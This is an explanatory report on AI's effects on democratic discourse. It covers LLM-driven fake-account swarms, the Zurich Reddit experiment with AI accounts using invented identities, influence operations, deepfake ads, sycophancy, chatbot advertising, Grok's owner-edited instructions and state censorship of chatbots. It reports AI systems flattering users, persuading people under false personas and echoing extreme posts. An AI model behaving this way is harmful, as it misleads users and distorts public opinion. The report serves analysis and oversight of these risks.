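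Suppose 100 residents comment online about a planned housing estate, and 40 of them support it. If 50 fake accounts also post in support, 90 of the 150 commenters (60%) seem to be in favour, and a minority view looks like the view of most of the town. Some opponents may then keep quiet because they think most of their neighbours disagree with them.

Operators of fake accounts used to need either staff to write posts or software that repeated the same text, which made the accounts easy to link to each other. An LLM can give each account its own style and personal history and can answer anyone who replies, so one person can run many more accounts.

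### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, describes where this could lead. Its 22 authors include Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who helped to show that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

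Their main worry is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable when those others made up their minds independently. If one operator writes for a thousand accounts, the accounts' agreement is evidence only of what the operator wants. A swarm could also pose as people on both political sides, imitating the cross-party agreement that systems such as Community Notes rely on.

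Schroeder and colleagues expect other harms too. Swarms could harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, or fill the web with pages meant for chatbots to absorb. Once people know that fake accounts are common, they may dismiss real opponents as bots.

The paper is a forecast, and its evidence is more about the parts of a swarm than about a whole swarm in operation. It cites laboratory studies of AI persuasion and of AI agents that develop shared norms. The best-measured precedent it mentions is the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency. Just 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's posts, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the agency relied on human labour, which limited its speed and its ability to experiment. But automating the writing would not by itself spread the posts beyond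 that 1% of users.

They propose several defences, and acknowledge weaknesses in most of them.

| Defence | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for unusual coordination | Finds fake accounts without anyone having to rule on what is true | Real protest movements also post in bursts, and swarms can learn to imitate them |
| Optional warnings on suspicious posts | Lets users hide or demote likely swarm content | Swarms can file false reports against genuine users |
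| Proof that a person holds the account | Makes thousands of accounts expensive to run | Many people lack identity documents, dissidents need anonymity, and thieves can take over verified accounts |
| Clearly labelled AI replies to propaganda | Gets accurate information to the communities under attack | A government could use the same tool against its critics |
| No advertising income or ranking benefit from fake engagement | Removes part of the profit | Platforms gain from inflated activity figures and may resist |

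Schroeder and colleagues don't expect these measures to stop every attack. They want to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover.

### The Reddit experiment

The best-known trial of disguised AI accounts on a real platform took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder reports that University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments there over about four months and earned 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers' draft paper suggested that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

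The accounts had false identities. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator points out that one was presented as a Black man and another as a survivor of sexual assault. The results therefore don't distinguish the effect of the arguments' quality from the effect of invented personal testimony. The forum also attracts people willing to reconsider, and a human comment there may be a quick, low-effort remark.

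The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after they had finished collecting data, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The forum bans undisclosed AI accounts, and none of its users had agreed to take part. The moderators noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on anyone. The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks, as The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports. Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action. The university opened an investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated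 comments* (2025).

Without a published paper, outsiders can't check the claim about persuasiveness. The episode gives some idea of how well platforms detect such accounts. Reddit's spam filters hid 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a copy of a 404 Media article. The filters did better than the headlines implied, but acted too late to prevent the experiment.

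The Zurich accounts also argued individually, so the experiment did not test false consensus. Researchers could test it ethically by inviting volunteers to a mock forum, varying the number of fake supporters of a view, and asking the volunteers to estimate how many people in the country hold it. The researchers would explain the deception afterwards.

### What real operations have achieved

AI companies can see some of the covert campaigns that use their models, and OpenAI publishes reports on those it shuts down. It rates how far each campaign's material spreads on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and isn't picked up more widely, a Category 3 campaign appears on several platforms and reaches some real audiences, and a Category 4 campaign has its material carried by mainstream media. In May 2024, none of the five operations OpenAI had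 exposed scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

Some of the campaigns OpenAI described in 2026 spread further. The table draws on OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and June report on campaigns from China.

| Campaign and likely origin | What it did | Audience | Category |
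|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", China | Criticized US tariffs | One platform, no pick-up | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Promoted a self-described expert community that ranks countries by "sovereignty" | Few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food", Russia | Wrote comments for pro-Russian accounts on X and Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | High 3 |
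| "No Bell", Russia | Published articles on African politics under an invented expert's name | About 3,000 followers for its largest known Facebook page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Trolling Stone", Russian-speaking users and one in Pakistan | Defended a Russian spiritual leader facing a criminal case in Argentina | Fewer than ten reactions to typical Facebook posts; articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |

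The operator of "Fish Food" asked ChatGPT for seven posts in one request, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most-viewed post came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. The posts had the same author and purpose, so the difference in views came mostly from the accounts. In 2024 OpenAI's Ben Nimmo had already told NPR, in a report carried by LAist, that AI does not solve propagandists' main problem, which is distribution.

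The two campaigns in Category 4 reached that level by placing articles in real news outlets, while their social media posts did badly. An Iranian operation used the same approach on a larger scale. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operation tried to place almost 100 stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and that some outlets published them. The Burke Institute's website used scholars' names to appear credible. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who hadn't known that the site was using her name. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank.

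The Breakout Scale measures how widely an operation spreads, which is a poor guide to some kinds of success. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described "cyber special operations" involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The tactics included filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts removed, forging documents and impersonating US officials. Such an operation succeeds if a critic stops speaking, even if hardly anyone sees its posts. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested that the operators went ahead without its help.

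OpenAI's reports cover only operations it caught, so a swarm that fooled everybody would not appear in them. The company also has an interest in how it describes these operations. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns fake accounts that criticized the data centres on which OpenAI's business depends. OpenAI does concede that it found no meaningful spread and that the operators were exploiting concerns real people already had.

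### Fabricated images and video in elections

Early fears about fabricated recordings (deepfakes) proved exaggerated. A 2024 study by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, cited by Government Technology, looked at more than 100 national elections since 2023 and found AI interference in 19. Candidates' results did not clearly differ from what polls had predicted. This comparison could detect only large, late effects, because polls would already reflect the effect of any fake that had circulated for weeks.

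The use of AI in political ads grew sharply in the 2026 US midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, found 220 ads made at least partly with AI by 11 October and put their cost at more than $137 million, according to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026). In the 2024 cycle, it found less than $50,000 of such spending. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 81% of the 2026 ads and Democrats 12%. The count is probably too low because it is often hard to tell whether an ad was made with AI.

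*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes several political ads made with AI. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible and speaking lines he never said. A group supporting Senate Republicans showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments. The ad did not disclose its use of AI, and Georgia law does not require disclosure. Four states prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more require disclosure, but no federal law specifically addresses the practice.

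These ads differ from covert operations because a campaign or registered group openly paid for them. They may still leave viewers with a false memory of something a candidate said or did. New York University's Center on Tech Policy predicts that the ads will be better at raising money and mobilizing supporters than at changing people's choice of candidate. Neither this prediction nor a large ad budget is evidence of the ads' actual effects.

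In a March 2026 poll for Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), only 3% of UK adults said it was very easy to tell whether a video was real or AI-generated. The poll measured confidence, so people's actual skill could be better or worse. Popular chatbots were not much help in detecting fakes when Ahmed's team at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested them between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

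Even a viewer who is good at spotting fakes would doubt a lot of real footage. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 videos are fake, and a viewer recognizes 90% of the fakes but wrongly suspects 10% of the real ones. The viewer will suspect 18 fakes and 98 real videos, so 84% of the suspected videos will be real.

### Provenance labels and the liar's dividend

A provenance label records where a file came from. In the more secure kind, a camera or program adds a digital signature, and software can check whether anyone has altered the file since. A valid signature proves that a particular device, program or organization signed this version, but not that the scene was unstaged or that the caption is true. A missing signature proves very little, because many genuine files never had one and a screenshot can remove it.

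Labels that depend on the maker's honesty are weaker. Only 27% of the AI ads in the Wesleyan count carried a disclaimer, leaving roughly 160 that viewers could mistake for real footage. Disclaimers can also be vague. An ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, carried a notice that AI had created it "in whole or in part", without identifying the invented scenes. Full Fact wants platforms and AI companies to adopt consistent labels that work across services. These would help people trace more files, but wouldn't establish whether what the files show is true.

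Signatures would be most useful to honest people whose real recordings come under attack. Dishonest people gain an advantage, called the liar's dividend, when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. During the 2024 presidential campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fabricated, because the crowd was not reflected in the side of her plane. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was at the wrong angle to reflect the crowd. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures, but a single recording of a private conversation would be much harder to defend.

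The evidence for a general effect is thin. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) cite limited findings that the tactic can work for politicians. They also cite a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after learning that the videos were fake. Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much, because politicians have always denied embarrassing facts and loyal supporters tend to accept the denial whatever the excuse.

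### The case against alarm

Simon and Altay apply the same reasoning to elections as a whole. More fake material matters only if it reaches people and persuades them, and they see obstacles to both. Falsehoods were already plentiful, and people who want them know where to look. Better quality adds little when an old photograph with a false caption works. Voters have limited attention, and they judge a video largely by its source, so they trust blurred footage from the BBC more than a perfect clip from a stranger.

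Persuasion is difficult even with a large audience. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. Even long-term romantic partners seldom convert each other politically, so Simon and Altay doubt that an AI companion would do better.

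*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, by Brendan Nyhan and three other political scientists, reaches a similar conclusion about public opinion. They expect AI to have a greater effect by making it cheaper for groups with few resources to produce material and monitor people.

Later evidence most clearly supports the sceptics' argument about attention. Most of the operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 struggled to find an audience on social media. In the eight-week test, an everyday chatbot's secret attempts at persuasion barely changed people's opinions.

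Other parts of Simon and Altay's case have weakened. They wrote that LLMs were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but the contest with expert debaters has since cast doubt on that. Hackenburg and colleagues add that participants had probably not just told the researchers what they wanted to hear, because part of the AI's effect lasted for months. Simon and Altay also noted that most campaigns in 2024 used AI only for minor tasks such as drafting emails, but the $137 million of advertising shows how quickly that changed. Their claim that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy also looks doubtful, now that real newspapers have printed articles by reporters and experts who don't exist.

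The two camps are partly arguing about different harms. The field experiments measured votes, and mostly tested messages that people could recognize as campaigning. They can't show how voters react when many fake accounts pose as their neighbours, or whether journalists give up after months of abuse from such accounts. Platforms hold data that would help answer both questions, including how many people saw each fake account before its removal.

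## Who steers the answers: flattery, advertising, owners and governments

A popular chatbot already has the kind of audience that covert operators have to find. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. A small change in how such a system answers can reach more people than most propaganda campaigns do. Pressure to change the answers can come from users, who like to hear that they are right, or from advertisers, owners and governments.

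### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy begins in post-training, when developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that human raters, and the software trained to imitate them, sometimes ranked a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake above a correct one.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. With one common method, the odds that a model flatters a user instead of correcting them change like this:

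new odds = old odds × (share of raters who prefer flattery ÷ share who prefer the correction)^k

Here k stands for how hard the training pushes towards high ratings. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to flatter or not, and 55% of raters prefer flattery. After training with k = 1, the model will flatter 55% of the time. With k = 10, it will do so 88% of the time, and with k = 20, 98%.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger. It withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, trials with users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

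OpenAI also wrote that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In the study that gave models participants' own chat histories, agreement with users rose most when a model received a short profile of the user, like the summary a memory feature keeps. The models' explanations of political topics moved towards a user's views only when the models could infer those views.

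### What flattery does to opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political subjects such as gun control with chatbots that either validated or challenged their opinions. Brief conversations with the flattering chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots, chose them more often and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased.

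The researchers then separated the warm tone from the content. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided choice of facts made opinions more extreme. A company that removed only the compliments would therefore leave most of the political harm in place. Fu and colleagues found the same kind of one-sidedness when models knew a user's politics.

Flattery affects private disputes too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more.

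In both sets of experiments, researchers set up the chatbots to flatter users strongly, so an ordinary chatbot may have less effect. The effects measured after a single conversation are also weak evidence of what months of use would do. But the experiments seriously weaken the idea that the market will correct the problem, because users who can't recognize flattery won't leave a chatbot over it.

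### The argument about advertising

Social media feeds took their current form partly because advertisers pay for attention. In June 2026, Brady and Finkel argued that advertising will shape chatbots in the same way. They expect a company that depends on advertising to make many small design choices that keep people talking, rather than let advertisers dictate answers, and flattery keeps people talking better than contradiction. The chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories did so by presenting evidence against their beliefs, which a system built for engagement would have little reason to do.

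OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. Users can turn off personalization, and those on the free tier can refuse ads if they accept fewer free messages a day.

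The advertising business's annualized revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year) passed $100 million within six weeks, according to Brady and Finkel, and $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries.

Google has been slower to bring ads to its chatbot than to its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that ads in AI Mode, which answers searches in conversation, are spreading to ten more countries and now also appear in follow-up questions in the United States. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts can influence those ads.

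In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. TechRadar quotes him as saying that users need to know an assistant's recommendations are "unbiased and untainted". Within months a senior Google executive was "not ruling them out", according to Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind is now hiring an engineering director to develop the ads. Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant to target ads on its other platforms. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads.

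### OpenAI's reply, and how far it goes

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence answers, advertisers never see conversations, and the company does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design consistent with the first claim. A separate system turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible ads and has a language model nominate candidates. ChatGPT can finish its reply even if that system fails.

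Brady and Finkel are concerned about how the company designs and trains the chatbot. The third promise bears on that concern, but this separation does not. OpenAI made a similar statement before it sold any ads, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), but said in the same post that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. People return to a useful chatbot, and the experiments on flattery suggest that they also return to one that agrees with them.

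OpenAI has already loosened some of its early limits on ads. At first it kept them away from sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads, and it had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). The company also plans to let businesses interact with users in "more native ways". None of this shows that answers have changed, but a promise about a product's design may no longer hold if the company changes that design.

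The financial pressure is still modest. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year is about $1 for each of a billion weekly users, while one Go subscriber pays $96 a year. That average understates the revenue from a typical ad viewer, since many users pay for an ad-free plan or live where ads have only just arrived. Even so, OpenAI currently gains much more from persuading someone to subscribe than from prolonging a chat, and longer chats also use more computing power.

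This is the optimists' strongest point. Subscribers pay for help with work and study, where mistakes soon become obvious, and they can easily try a rival. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made an argument about fairness when Anthropic mocked chatbot ads in Super Bowl commercials. He said that free access gives people agency and that Anthropic sells an expensive product to "rich people", AIChief reports. If a source of facts were available only to paying subscribers, not many people could rely on it.

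But switching chatbots may become harder as they remember more about their users. Competition also rewards accuracy only when customers can tell which answers are accurate, and they seldom can in politics.

Personalization may matter as much as the source of funding. Advertising also paid for the network newscasts of the 1960s, which gave most Americans much the same news. Every viewer of a channel saw the same programme, so a network could not please Democrats with one version and Republicans with another. A feed can show each group a different version, and a chatbot with memory can tailor its answers even more thoroughly.

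Chatbot answers can also include ads that the chatbot's maker did not sell. AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, often get information from outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined tools that insert ads into what they return. Markers in the text disclosed the commercial relationship in 75.8% of cases but rarely separated the ad from the ordinary results. An assistant that writes its reply from such material could present a paid recommendation as its own advice, and rules about labelled boxes under the answer would not prevent this.

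### What Grok's owner has changed

A chatbot's owner can change its answers far more directly than an advertiser can. The owner writes the chatbot's standing instructions in ordinary text, and a sentence added to them takes effect in every conversation at once. The best-documented examples come from Grok, partly because users can see its replies on X.

| Date | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
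| February 2025 | An instruction told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Users found it, and xAI removed it and blamed an employee |
| May 2025 | Somebody added an instruction about a political topic, without authorization according to xAI | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects |
| July 2025 | xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and older instructions to match the tone of other posts became active again | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI apologized |
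| July 2025 | xAI released a new model, Grok 4 | It sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI told it to rely on its own analysis |

In its apology, xAI blamed the worst posts on the older instructions, which were active for 16 hours and led Grok to echo extreme posts to be engaging. If that is right, the failure was partly an extreme case of flattery.

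Smaller changes to a chatbot's answers are harder to notice. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September 2025 that, by 11 July, answers to more than half had shifted to the right. About a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues. When one user asked about the biggest threat to Western civilization, Grok named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates.

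Yet Grok still often contradicts its owner's side, as it did over the shooting of Renee Good and in its verdicts on posts from Republican-leaning accounts. One explanation that fits the evidence is that an owner can tilt a model's opinions more easily than its factual claims. A question about the greatest threat to civilization has no checkable answer, so a one-sentence instruction can determine what the model says. When the question is about a filmed event, the model finds the same news reports as other models do, and an instruction strong enough to override those reports tends to cause obvious failures elsewhere.

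That is reassuring only about crude interference, which is the kind people catch. If a company changed its post-training gradually, there would be no suspicious sentence for anyone to find.

Musk has also tried to change the sources. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok as an alternative to Wikipedia. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared the two in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia, but articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed more than others. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of links to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

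Grokipedia's influence extends beyond Grok. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that ChatGPT had cited it in answers to several questions. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, describe such feedback loops, in which AI systems draw on one another's output, as one of three main ways that AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. The other two are manipulation, which includes sycophancy, and people's growing habit of letting machines think for them. The researchers expect all three to reinforce one another. Someone who has stopped checking answers will not notice that two chatbots agree because both used the same unreliable page.

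### Governments

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", which means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments. The order covers only government purchases, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may find it simplest to change it for everyone.

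In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They were also to ask sellers for a way to report bad answers and for documents such as model descriptions and acceptable-use policies. A company can largely comply by disclosing how it shapes its models. This is a fairly light burden, and the disclosures could help outsiders too.

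The order's weakness is its definition of neutrality. Its main example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", a cause the president's political opponents support, and the officials who judge neutrality answer to the president, who has a stake in the result. A later administration could keep the wording and choose a different example. The order's effect on ordinary answers is hard to isolate because companies changed their models for many other reasons over the same months.

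China regulates chatbots' answers directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard set out how to test models for this. Developers had to keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that it should answer. In testing, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions put to it from the first list and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second list stops developers from passing with a model that refuses everything, and it makes the censorship less obvious to ordinary users.

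For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Censored training text could explain some of this, but the gap remained when the researchers asked in English, where the models had more uncensored text to learn from.

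Many Chinese models are free to download, so companies elsewhere build products on them and may pass the omissions on to their users. Tests that cover only American politics will miss these omissions. In John Burn-Murdoch's simulation, DeepSeek moderated American opinion about as well as GPT and Gemini did.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

All four pressures can change answers without making users trust a chatbot less, and flattery may make them trust it more. When OpenAI expanded its advertising in March 2026, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is evidence for investors that users have not left, but it doesn't help users judge whether they should keep using the chatbot.

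In an invented example, two chatbots are each right 90% of the time. The first always sounds confident, and its users accept 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The second marks the answers it is unsure of, so its users accept 90% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones.

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that users accept | 95% | 85% |
| Answers that are wrong and that users accept | 9.5% | 4% |

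A poll would find that people trust the first chatbot more, although it misleads them more than twice as often.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google paper by Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), proposes three grounds for deserved trust. A system should show competence in the subject, including the ability to tell established fact from speculation. It should give its reasons in a form that others can prove wrong, and state what evidence would overturn its conclusion. It should also behave honestly, including about the limits of its knowledge. They add that a system's trustworthiness depends on the institutions around it, as a scientist's does on peer review.

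#### Published rules

Published rules let outsiders compare what a company intends with what its chatbot does. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under these rules, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. The rules also require it to avoid false balance and to state clear evidence plainly, even when some people will dislike it. Claude is also not supposed to flatter users or encourage them to rely on it more than is good for them.

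Such a document states aims that training may not achieve, but publication can still help. After the episode in May 2025, xAI began to publish Grok's standing instructions, so in July outsiders could read the line about "politically incorrect" claims. They could not see that older instructions were also active. Similarly, X's published ranking code doesn't prove what its servers run.

#### Tests of even-handedness

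In November 2025, Anthropic also released a test that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, and another model judges whether the responses are equally thorough and willing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

The differences at the top are too small to mean much, especially as a Claude model did the main grading. A good score also doesn't establish accuracy, since a model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would look perfectly even-handed. Each score describes one version of a model under test conditions, so it could miss a brief failure like Grok's worst, which lasted 16 hours, or a shift like the one in Törnberg and Schimmel's study, where the models changed sides when a user mentioned being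 a conservative.

Figures from a company's own traffic also need careful interpretation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 0.5% of answers were about politics, up to 2% of those could show signs of bias.

#### Outside audits

These problems are a reason for outsiders to repeatedly test the product people actually use. Some have started with advertising. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants regulators to require regular independent audits, ban paid influence over responses, and make companies separate the staff who tune ads from those who shape the model's behaviour.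 The last measure resembles the old division between a newspaper's advertising department and its newsroom. It would address Brady and Finkel's concern only if the staff who shape the model's behaviour also had no targets for return visits.

An audit could measure flattery by asking the same factual questions from accounts with a long left-wing history, a long right-wing history or no history, and counting the facts each answer leaves out. Repeating the audit every month would also reveal gradual changes by an owner. Marchal and colleagues suggest that companies keep a public log of significant updates and retract answers that prove false. Newspapers have long printed corrections, but chatbot users are usually not told when an earlier answer was wrong.

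#### Sources and reasons

Links to sources let users check an answer, though few people click on them and the linked page doesn't always support the claim. Marchal and colleagues want chatbots to also explain how they weighed conflicting evidence. They acknowledge that the reasoning a model displays may not be what produced its answer, and that people who see a long explanation sometimes trust the system more without reading it. A simple visual mark that distinguishes scientific consensus from a handful of blogs might help users more than several paragraphs of explanation.

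#### A choice of providers

Competition between chatbots limits how far any one owner or government can steer the answers. When Grok gives a strange answer, anyone can ask Claude or Gemini the same question, and a disagreement is at least a warning that one of them may be wrong. This protection is weaker when the chatbots share a mistake. Marchal and colleagues worry that systems trained on overlapping data for similar goals will favour the same ways of framing a problem and crowd out less common knowledge.

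More varied chatbots would reduce that risk, but they would also make it easier for people to pick one that suits their politics, as some X users may already be doing. The agreement between Grok and Perplexity about which side's posts are less accurate is more convincing because different companies run them, but it would become less so if either company began adjusting its answers to keep customers.
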